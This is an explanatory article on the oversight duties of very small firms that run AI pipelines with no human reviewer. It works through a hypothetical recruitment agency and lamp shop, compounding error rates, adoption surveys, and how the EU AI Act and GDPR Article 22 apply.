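# Human oversight duties for small businesses that run fully automated AI pipelines

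## Small businesses that run AI from end to end without a reviewer

An unattended pipeline is a chain of AI calls and ordinary software that runs from input to real-world effect with no person reviewing individual cases. The output of each call becomes the input of the next, and the final step might send an email, move money, or deny an applicant an interview. Banks and insurers have automated decisions for decades, with whole departments to build and check the software. A business with a handful of staff can now do much the same with rented AI models and very little programming.

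Running AI without a reviewer fits poorly with many rules on automated systems, which assume that a person reviews what the system does or at least supervises it. A firm of three people may have nobody to spare for either job. Whether such a firm can meet its duties in some other way, and who should carry them if it can't, depends a good deal on how people build these pipelines and where the pipelines fail.

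### One application, five calls

A hypothetical recruitment agency with three staff receives 2,000 job applications a month. It is a micro-business, which in EU law means a firm with fewer than 10 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most 2 million euros. Reading the applications at three minutes each would take 100 hours a month, so the owner has chained together five AI calls that read, score and answer them. The agency rents the AI model from another company, the model provider, and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

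Late on a Sunday evening, a woman applies for a job as a warehouse shift supervisor. Her CV is a two-column PDF with jobs on the left and dates on the right.

The first call turns the PDF into plain text. The model provider controls the model and when a newer version replaces it, while the agency controls the instruction sent with the file and the file types it accepts. If the model runs the two columns together, six years as a supervisor could be recorded as one year. A person comparing the PDF with the text would probably notice the error.

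The second call extracts her skills and experience into a list under the agency's headings (licences, languages, years in charge of staff). It works from the first call's text rather than the PDF, so it records "one year" as a fact. A reviewer could have caught the error here, but only by checking the list against the original CV, because the list matches the text from the first call.

The third call scores the list against the job description the employer wrote, using a scoring instruction the agency wrote. Neither the employer nor the agency can inspect how the model arrives at the score. She gets 58 out of 100. A recruiter who read the CV alongside the score might well have disagreed with it.

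The fourth call applies a cut-off of 65, which the agency alone set and which ordinary code could also apply. This is the natural point for human review, because the earlier steps prepare for the decision and the later ones carry it out. A colleague could have looked at every application below the cut-off, or just at those within ten points of it.

The fifth call writes a polite rejection and passes it to the agency's email service, which sends it. The model wrote the message and the email company delivered it, but the agency gave the software permission to send without asking. A person could have held the draft until Monday morning, but nobody did, and she received the rejection at 11:02.

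No one at the agency has seen her name. The agency cannot change the model, but it or a freelancer chose how to connect the calls, and it could add a pause at any of those connections. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The company that provides the model is not necessarily the legal provider of the finished pipeline.

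### In the loop, on the loop, or nowhere near it

With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. The agency would have this if a colleague had to approve each reply before it went out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. For example, a colleague could watch the scores and replies as they appear and stop the run if something looks off.

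The agency has neither arrangement, though this can be hard to tell from outside. Monitored and unattended pipelines may use identical software, and the difference is in what people do. If nobody opens the dashboard, the pipeline is unattended. In November 2026, Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* summarised guidance from Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that promotes AI adoption. The centre gives the example of a chatbot and sees little danger if it handles easy queries during the working day while an employee monitors it. The danger increases if the firm leaves the same bot running day and night with nobody watching and lets it handle harder queries.

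Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same point more generally in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer, and argue that autonomy is a design decision. Developers can choose how much a model of fixed ability does without a person. So the recruitment agency has no reviewer because its owner decided to do without one, not because models got better.

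How much that matters depends on what the pipeline does. A two-person web shop that sells lamps, for example, might use AI to read refund requests, look up the order, apply the returns policy, and send a reply along with any refund due. This pipeline is built much like the agency's, and nobody reviews its cases either. But a customer who is wrongly refused a refund knows what she bought and roughly what the shop owes her, so she will write again. If the shop wrongly pays out, it loses the price of a lamp and can find the loss in its accounts.

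The woman who applied for the warehouse job has only a polite email. She cannot see the 58 or the five missing years, so she has little reason to suspect a fault. The agency won't find out either, because its books don't record the good candidates it never met. She could have lost a year's wages. EU law accordingly classes the sifting of job applications as high-risk. According to Dynamic Business, the Australian guidance accepts automated monitoring for low-stakes uses but calls for mandatory human review of high-stakes decisions. A fault at the shop could still do harm. If it refused every refund on one model of lamp, many people could lose small sums before anyone added them up.

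### How errors accumulate

Suppose each of the agency's five steps handles 98% of applications correctly. For a single step that means 40 faulty applications out of 2,000. But an application comes through clean only if all five steps get it right, and if a fault at one step has nothing to do with faults at the others, the chances multiply:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About 90.4% of applications are processed without a fault. The other 9.6%, about 192 people a month, have at least one fault in their case. With a chain of ten such steps, only 81.7% of applications would be fault-free. Shortening the chain by having ordinary code do the fourth step would raise the share from 90.4% to 92.2%, provided the code never gets that step wrong.

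However, the steps in a real pipeline are rarely independent. A CV with an odd layout may cause an error in the first call, and the garbled text may then cause errors in the second and third. All five calls may also use the same model and share its weaknesses. If each step averages 98% accuracy over all the applications it receives, the share processed without error must lie between 90% and 98%. It is 98% if the steps all fail on the same 2% of applications, and 90% if no two steps ever fail on the same one, because the errors then affect 10% of applications. The textbook figure of 90.4% is almost at the bottom of that range.

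That is good for the total number of faulty cases but less good for the people affected, because correlated faults tend to hit the same kind of applicant every time, such as everyone who used a certain CV template or has foreign qualifications. The faults also arrive unevenly. If the model provider replaces the model and the new version reads two-column CVs worse than the old one, the agency could see few faults in spring and many in June.

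The result also depends on how the 98% was measured. If the agency tested each step separately on clean input, for example by giving the scoring call skill lists that a person had already corrected, then 98% is the chance that a step succeeds *given that everything before it went right*. Multiplying these chances gives 90.4% whether or not the steps are independent, as long as the test cases resemble the ones that reach each step in live use. An owner who reads "98%" in a test report should find out whether it was measured this way.

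Some errors don't change the outcome. If the first call misspells the applicant's street, her score stays the same. If the third call scores her three points too low, the result changes only when she is within three points of the cut-off. If one fault in four changes the outcome, each step avoids such a fault 99.5% of the time, and all five do so 97.5% of the time. About 50 applicants a month then get the wrong answer, instead of 192. The one-in-four figure is made up, and the agency could learn the real proportion only by looking at cases.

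A pipeline's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong, therefore depends on the standard used to judge them. The agency might count every fault, only wrong rejections, or only wrong rejections of people the employer would have hired. The five steps can also all work as designed and still produce a bad decision. If 65 is a poor choice of cut-off, or the scoring instruction favours the wrong experience, no step has failed and the multiplication does not reveal the problem.

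### How common this is

Nobody has counted the micro-businesses that run unattended AI pipelines. The available evidence comes from one model provider's traffic and from official surveys, which mostly cover broader topics.

The traffic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It examines how much independence customers give to agents, defined as AI systems equipped with tools that let them take actions. The study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. A tool call is a single use of a tool, for instance to run code or send a message. Claude classified each call from its context, including the customer's instructions and the conversation so far.

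By this method, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. For 73% of the calls, a human appeared to be in the loop "in some way", which is looser than the definition above. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and the researchers give sending an email to a customer as an example. The final steps at the recruitment agency and the lamp shop both fall in that group.

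Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to let the software run. The second explanation draws on data from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). That shift doesn't describe the recruitment agency, because nobody is in its office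 on Sunday night to watch the screen and interrupt.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. When its staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a human when none was. The usual cause was text that a person had written but the software was only processing, such as a user's message under moderation. A CV is also this kind of text. The figures can also miss human involvement, because a customer may review the output later, where the model provider can't observe it. The hand check could not measure this, so it is safest to treat the figures as upper bounds only on involvement visible in the call itself.

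A larger problem with using these numbers here is that they are counts of tool calls, not businesses. A programming agent that edits files all day contributes thousands of calls, and software engineering makes up nearly half the sample. A small firm's pipeline contributes a few, or possibly none. If ordinary software carries text from one model call to the next and sends the final email itself, as it may well do at the recruitment agency, the model never uses a tool and the pipeline falls outside the study. The sample also covers only one company's customers, in late 2025 and early 2026, and mixes live use with tests. It does show that over a quarter of agent actions had no visible human involvement, but not how many of the firms behind them were small.

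Most official business surveys measure whether a firm uses AI at all, and their figures for the smallest firms vary widely. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), fewer than 20% of American firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI in any business function between December 2025 and May 2026, compared with 37% of firms with at least 250. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the share at 28% of businesses with up to nine employees in June 2026. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found a share of 41% for micro-businesses, but it counted only those that handle digitised data, and its definition of AI use was broad enough to include an owner who asks ChatGPT something instead of searching the web.

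*AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports that 43% of the small and medium-sized Australian firms surveyed had "some level" of AI adoption from December 2025 to February 2026, slightly down from 45% the quarter before. The National AI Centre first published the report in May 2026, although Dynamic Business wrote in November that the centre had "just shared" the figure. The survey reaches at least 400 owners and decision-makers a month and is not limited to micro-businesses. The figure does not measure unattended use, but Saadeldin adds that agents remain "largely untapped" among these firms.

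Surveys elsewhere also find few small firms with agents. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026), an OECD report, covers 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Of these, 74% were self-employed or had fewer than ten staff. Among those that used AI, 3.6% had agents, mainly for multi-step workflows such as bookings, invoices or marketing campaigns, which is close to what the lamp shop does. That is about 45 firms. The OECD recruited the sample through online platforms and does not regard it as representative.

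Chatbots are more widespread, and one that answers customers directly may be the simplest unattended pipeline. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) found that 19.2% of businesses of all sizes had used AI in the past year and that 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots, or roughly one business in twenty overall. The UK government found that 4% of British micro-businesses with digitised data used customer service chatbots. Neither source records whether anyone monitored the chatbots.

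A few surveys come closer to measuring review. Interviewers for *AI Adoption Research*, by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asked AI-using firms in spring 2025 how much human oversight they applied to AI outputs. At least some input or checking was reported by 84%, significant checking by 67%, and none by only 2%. But the survey excluded firms with fewer than five employees, such as the recruitment agency, and managers were reporting on their own diligence. In Australia, Saadeldin found that only about half of AI-using firms check outputs before they affect customers, though some of the other half presumably use AI for internal work that no customer sees. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 66% of AI-using firms use it solely to augment tasks. The remaining third are not necessarily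 running AI unattended, since someone may still check the result when software takes over a task.

The closest thing to a count comes from a question the UK government added to its business data survey, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. The government asked firms that use AI whether they had "tools or systems that make decisions automatically without human involvement". 5% said yes, and the share differed little between sole traders (5%) and large businesses (8%). Since 86% of UK businesses handle digitised data and 41% of those use AI, the firms that said yes make up a little under 2% of all UK businesses.

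That figure is rough and quite possibly too low. The government warns that firms may not understand the term as the survey meant it, and an owner who thinks of her five calls as an email tool could honestly answer no. But the question also covers older rule-based software, and a firm could answer yes whether its system makes decisions about people's jobs or only reorders printer paper.

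## What the EU AI Act requires of a small business with no reviewer

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since August 2024. Its duties depend mainly on what a system is for and are heaviest for high-risk systems. Firms in the EU must follow it whatever their size, and so must firms elsewhere if their systems produce output for use in the EU. For example, it would apply to a London agency that uses AI to screen applicants for a warehouse in Rotterdam.

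The rules on human oversight do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the start of the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The recruitment agency therefore has about a year to prepare. Its duties depend on whether its pipeline is high-risk and whether the agency is the provider, the deployer or both.

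### Why the agency's pipeline is high-risk

Systems can be high-risk because they are safety parts of regulated products or because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. The agency's pipeline analyses and filters job applications and evaluates candidates, which are both uses listed under point 4, on employment.

Article 6(3) offers a way out for systems on the list that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. A system qualifies if it only does one of these things:

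- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

The most detailed official reading of these exceptions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It covers recruitment at length, and some of the agency's five calls would have a good case for an exception if each stood alone. The Commission regards converting file formats as preparatory, which fits the first call. The second call is less clear. A system that organises information from CVs for recruiters to search can qualify, but one that produces competence profiles on which shortlisting depends cannot. The third call does not qualify, because a score is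 an evaluation. The fifth somewhat resembles the acknowledgement emails that the Commission exempts, but it delivers a rejection.

None of this helps the agency, because the European Commission would assess the chain as a whole. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, their joint purpose determines the classification, and a component keeps its exception only if it is separable and does not feed the decision. The same applies to agentic systems that act through linked steps. At the agency, every later step depends on the text from the first call. The rule makes sense, because the warehouse applicant lost five years of experience in a step that looks purely clerical.

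The agency would lose the exceptions even without this rule, because a system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. Scoring how well a woman's experience suits her to run a warehouse shift is almost certainly profiling, though sorting people by age or height may not be.

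The agency's pipeline would still be high-risk if the owner hired someone to approve the rejections, because in the European Commission's view human involvement does not change a system's purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who can override every recommendation. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor, such as tidying up work a person has completed.

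The owner could avoid these duties by having the software do less. If it only filed CVs in a database, acknowledged applications and scheduled interviews, each part would match an example that the Commission exempts. But then the staff would have to go back to reading the applications themselves, which would take 100 hours a month. A small difference in function can also make a tool high-risk. The Commission exempts a CV database that recruiters can search, but not a tool that searches an agency's CVs for skills or years of experience and returns a shortlist. A provider that relies on an exception must also document its reasoning before first use and register the system in an EU database.

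These guidelines could still change. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for them, but the European Commission did not publish its draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. This matters little for the agency, because Annex III explicitly lists the filtering of job applications and the profiling rule is in the Act itself.

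### How a three-person firm becomes a provider

The agency is a deployer because it uses the pipeline under its own authority for its business. It is very probably also the provider, a role with much heavier duties.

A business that never sells software can still be a provider under Article 3(3), because the definition includes putting a system into service, and Article 3(11) defines that to include supply for the firm's own use. It doesn't matter whether the owner or a freelancer connected the five calls, because the definition also covers having a system developed. The agency can be a provider even though it rents its model, since the Act's term "downstream provider" covers a provider that integrates a model into an AI system, whether the model is its own or another company's.

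The agency would have a weak argument if it claimed that it never put anything into service under its own name because its pipeline has no name. The rejections go out in the agency's name. And if an unnamed in-house tool had no provider, nobody would have to meet the design requirements for it, and the words "for own use" would cover very little.

Article 25(1)(c) can make the agency a provider even if it builds nothing. A firm takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, for example by instructing a general-purpose office assistant to score CVs. The original vendor is then no longer the provider of that particular system. It must still share information and give technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers were not to turn its product into a high-risk system.

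Whether the owner has changed the system's purpose depends partly on how the vendor presents it. Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk from the start if the vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant ranking job candidates. In that case the vendor is already the provider of a high-risk system, and the agency remains a deployer. This principle helps a business that buys a finished assistant more than one that builds its own system around a model it accesses through an API. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, so small firms cannot yet be sure when a deployer becomes a provider.

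The safest way for the agency to remain only a deployer is to buy a product that the vendor sells for screening applicants. It must not put its own brand on the product or substantially modify it, because either step would make it a provider. The difference in workload is large:

| | The agency buys a screening product | The agency builds its own pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Deployer | Provider and deployer |
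| Human oversight | Appoints an overseer and follows the vendor's instructions | Designs the oversight measures, then carries them out |
| Records | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Also writes technical documentation and keeps it for ten years |
| Management | Monitors the system in use | Also runs a risk management process and a quality management system |
| Before first use | Checks that its use fits the instructions | Also assesses conformity, signs an EU declaration, applies the CE marking and registers the system |

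The provider of a recruitment system carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside inspector. A business that builds its own pipeline therefore writes the instructions, judges whether they are good enough and then follows them. A national market surveillance authority can check the result, but normally only once the system is running.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and Article 26 covers how the deployer runs it. The oversight measures under Article 14 must suit the system's risks, context and level of autonomy. The provider can build measures into the software, such as a queue that holds rejections before they go out, or specify measures for the deployer to take, such as a daily check of the rejection rate. Many systems will need both.

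Whoever does the overseeing must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. At the agency, this person should know that the first call can garble two-column CVs, and should notice if rejections double after a model update.
- Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
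- Interpret the output correctly, including what a score of 58 does and does not say about an applicant.
- Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system at all.
- Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For the agency, a safe state could mean that unsent replies stay in the drafts folder.

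Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A three-person firm may find authority the easiest to provide, since the overseer could well be the owner. Competence is harder, because someone who can connect five AI calls may not know how to judge the scores, and an experienced recruiter may not know how to stop the software.

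The deployer must also monitor the system, follow the instructions for use and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so if the agency found that its scoring was unlawfully discriminating against older applicants, it might have to report this immediately.

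A deployer must also inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. The email sent to the woman who applied for the warehouse job did not mention that the agency used AI. After December 2027 the agency would have to tell her, so she would at least have a reason to ask whether the software had read her CV properly.

The agency recruits for private employers, so it does not have to assess the impact on fundamental rights before it starts using AI. Article 27 requires that assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission has drafted a form for the assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*), which is open for comment until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk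 (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says who the overseer is or exactly how to do the job. She is largely right about how to do the job. The Act sets no number of hours, maximum caseload or qualification, and the Commission has not yet published its planned guidelines on these duties. The Act deliberately lets the business choose the overseer, leaving it free to organise its own staff. The agency has at most three candidates.

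### Whether someone must read every application

The Act does not expressly require a person to look at each of the 2,000 monthly applications, and its wording suggests that no one has to. No court has ruled on this because the duty has not started.

Article 14 mostly requires that the overseer be *able* to monitor, override and stop the system, and nothing in it requires a person to approve every output. The best evidence for this reading is the exception in Article 14(5) for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can relax this rule for police and border authorities. The legislators clearly knew how to require a check of each case, and they did not require one for recruitment. They also tied oversight to a system's level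 of autonomy, which would be odd if every high-risk decision needed a person's approval. Recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, describes an overseer who decides "if, when and how to intervene".

Article 14 can arguably be read more strictly, to mean that someone should see at least the doubtful rejections before they go out. Its aims include preventing or minimising risks to fundamental rights, and a recruiter cannot override a rejection she doesn't know about. The warehouse applicant received her rejection at 11:02 on a Sunday night, when everyone who could have intervened was at home. Oversight must also suit the risk, and missing out on a job is a serious harm.

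The more convincing interpretation is that the Act requires a particular person to actually supervise the system, but not to review every case. The stricter reading is correct that a power nobody uses is not effective oversight, but Article 14(5) makes it hard to argue that someone must read all 2,000 applications. The agency doesn't meet even the milder requirement, because nobody there has the job of supervising the system. It could get much closer by putting one recruiter in charge, showing her the scores and rejection rates, and holding rejections until she has had a chance to look at them.

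The recruiter's work could include checking a sample of applications afterwards. Article 26(5) requires monitoring on the basis of the instructions for use but doesn't specify a method or frequency. Article 14 also mentions reversing an output, which can only happen after the system has produced it. If the recruiter checks 100 random applications a month at three minutes each, the work takes about five hours. If 50 of the 2,000 applicants get the wrong answer, as in the earlier estimate, her sample will contain two or three of them on average. Over a few months, that might reveal a recurring fault with two-column CVs. But most of the people affected would not be in the sample, and their rejections would stand unless she went back and found the other applications with the same fault.

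If the recruiter finds a wrong rejection within days, the agency can apologise and put the applicant forward, but once the employer has hired somebody else, the rejection can no longer be reversed. So sampling can plausibly count as monitoring, but it is unlikely to satisfy Article 14 on its own. The recruiter also needs a way to stop the pipeline and to correct decisions in time.

An agency that buys its software may face stricter oversight requirements than one that builds it. If the vendor's instructions require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, the agency has to follow them. An agency that builds its own software writes its own instructions and can choose lighter oversight, provided it can defend the choice in its documentation. In both cases, Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and complying with the AI Act does not guarantee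 compliance with Article 22.

### What relief small firms get

Small firms face much lower maximum fines. For most breaches of a provider's or deployer's duties, Article 99 caps fines at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The cap is the lower of the two for small and medium-sized firms and the higher for large companies. If the agency turns over 300,000 euros a year, its maximum fine is 9,000 euros.

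That is less than the 24,000 euros a year it would cost to read everything, at 100 hours a month and 20 euros an hour, so an owner who thought only about fines might prefer to take the risk. But the authorities can also order a provider to bring its system into compliance. The Act probably does not require the agency to read everything, either. Five hours of sampling a month would cost 1,200 euros a year, though the agency would also have to pay for the other oversight measures and the paperwork.

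Small and medium-sized providers may submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must design. A provider's quality management system can be proportionate to the provider's size, but it must still achieve the level of protection the Act requires.

The oversight duty still applies to small businesses, since neither Article 14 nor Article 26 has a size threshold in Osborne Clarke's copy of the text. Under Article 63 of the Act as adopted in 2024, micro-businesses could simplify parts of their quality management but still had to meet the other requirements, explicitly including Article 14. Applying the duty regardless of size makes sense because a wrong rejection harms an applicant just as much when it comes from a small agency.

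Article 111(2) offers the most generous relief, and it applies to businesses of any size. If a system is already in service before the high-risk rules start, they apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers both providers and deployers, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the agency's pipeline is running before 2 December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly after that, the agency might never have to appoint an overseer under the Act.

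Relying on this exemption would be risky because model providers retire old models, and it is unclear whether a replacement counts as a significant change in the design of the agency's system. The agency may not have changed anything itself, but a different model would be reading and scoring the applications. The exemption also discourages owners from redesigning a flawed pipeline, since a redesign could end the exemption.

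The amendments also weakened Article 4, which concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. Now they have to take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Unlike the oversight rules, this duty already applies, and it covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. For the agency, a short course and some time with the software's documentation might be enough. The overseer of a high-risk system will still need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

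### How little the Act asks of the lamp shop

The two-person lamp shop has no reviewer either, but its refund pipeline is not high-risk because Annex III is a closed list that does not include refunds. The shop therefore has no duties under Articles 14 and 26. That could change if it added a tool to judge whether customers can afford to pay in instalments, because the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

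Apart from the literacy duty, the shop's main concern is transparency. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*). If the shop buys a finished chatbot, the vendor must build in the notice. If the shop put its own pipeline together, it is probably the provider, for the same reasons as the agency. A fluent email signed with the shop's name does not make it obvious that software wrote it, so the shop should disclose this at the top of the first reply.

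Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A shop with two staff is unlikely to develop its own watermark for refund emails, so in practice it will depend on the marking that comes with the model.

None of these duties requires anyone at the shop to review a refund decision. If the pipeline wrongly refused every return of one model of lamp for six months, the shop could well be in breach of consumer law, which also applies. It would not be in breach of the AI Act's oversight rules, because the Act imposes no oversight duty on the shop.

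## Rules on decisions made about people without human involvement

The AI Act probably allows the recruitment agency to answer applications that nobody has read, as long as someone supervises the pipeline. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is stricter and has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement, and has no exemption for small firms.

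Fines under the GDPR can also be much larger. Under the AI Act, the agency would risk at most 9,000 euros. The GDPR's ceiling for breaches of Article 22 is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for small firms. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a three-person firm would not pay anything close to that, but its fine could still exceed a few thousand euros.

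### The three conditions of Article 22

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The rejection the warehouse applicant received on Sunday night seems to meet all three conditions.

The owner could dispute the first one by arguing that she made the decision when she chose the cut-off of 65, and that the software merely applied it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, accepts this argument in simple cases. Its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to take and lets a machine reject the others. But the ICO treats an outcome as a decision if it involves evaluating personal information, and her agency compares the cut-off with a score produced by such an evaluation. The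 owner would have a better argument if the software only rejected people who had ticked a box to say they had no forklift licence.

Under the second condition, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person merely clicks "approve". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this reading to 2017 guidelines by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced. Human involvement had to be meaningful, "not a token review". The agency has no review of any kind.

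The third condition, that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, is the easiest to settle. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when a company cancels a contract. Similarly significant effects are harder to define, but Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples, one of which is "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention".

Losing work for a short time can also be significant. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automated decisions about drivers. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers flagged for fraud or with low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. The Dutch authority also found that software had permanently blocked some drivers with low ratings, which Uber disputes. The fine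 would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed, and the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that no court has given a final ruling.

The lamp shop is harder to classify. A wrongly refused refund concerns a customer's contractual rights, but she keeps those rights despite the automated refusal, and the price of a lamp is rarely significant. Article 22 therefore probably doesn't apply to most of the shop's refund decisions. It would be more likely to apply to refunds for expensive items, such as a 2,000-euro chandelier.

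### When a score counts as the decision

The agency might try to avoid making decisions by dropping the rejection emails and sending each employer a list of applicants, with their scores, to choose from. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a very similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments.

A consumer who was refused credit because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA asked SCHUFA to explain the logic and erase the data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".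 The court was also concerned that consumers would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the consumer nothing under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated because it had never seen the calculation.

The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning isn't limited to financial decisions. If employers interview only people the agency scores above 65, the agency is probably still making automated decisions. The agency would have a stronger defence if employers read every CV and used the scores only to choose which to read first.

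The court also settled an old dispute over whether a person has to claim the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the British law firm Bristows, explains that the court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which nobody has to invoke. So the agency can be in breach from its first automated rejection, even if no applicant complains.

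### Why the exceptions barely help the agency

A firm may make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person gives explicit consent. EU law has no general authorisation for automated recruitment, so the agency would have to rely on contract or consent.

The contract exception covers decisions necessary for entering into a contract with "a data controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. That wording could cover the applicant's future contract with the warehouse, even though the agency is not a party to it. Necessity is harder to show. The Working Party's guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to draw up a shortlist. The agency gets 2,000 a month for all its posts, and reading them would take 100 hours,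 well under one full-time job. That would be expensive for a firm of three, but expense alone is a weak argument for necessity.

Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who needs a job and has only one way to apply has little freedom to refuse. The recruitment agency could give applicants more freedom by letting them choose between an automated decision within an hour and a human decision within two weeks. If one applicant in ten chose the human decision, a recruiter would need ten hours a month to read those applications. The agency would also have to treat both groups fairly, because applicants would soon stop choosing the slower route if it never led to an interview.

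Article 22(4) also restricts automated decisions based on special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. They are allowed only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. CVs often contain such data. An applicant may explain a two-year gap by an illness or list a trade union post, and the agency's second call could pass this on to the third. The agency would need to remove such details before scoring and check that the removal works.

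Even a firm with a valid contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For the warehouse applicant, a recruiter with the power to reverse the rejection would have to review her case, preferably with the PDF open beside the extracted list. The Sunday email offered her none of these safeguards. The agency's pipeline very probably breaches Article 22, and adding a contact address would not be enough without a valid exception.

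### What the agency must explain

The applicant can also ask how the decision was made. The GDPR requires controllers to disclose that they use automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences for the person. They must provide this information when they collect the data and again if the person asks for a copy of that data.

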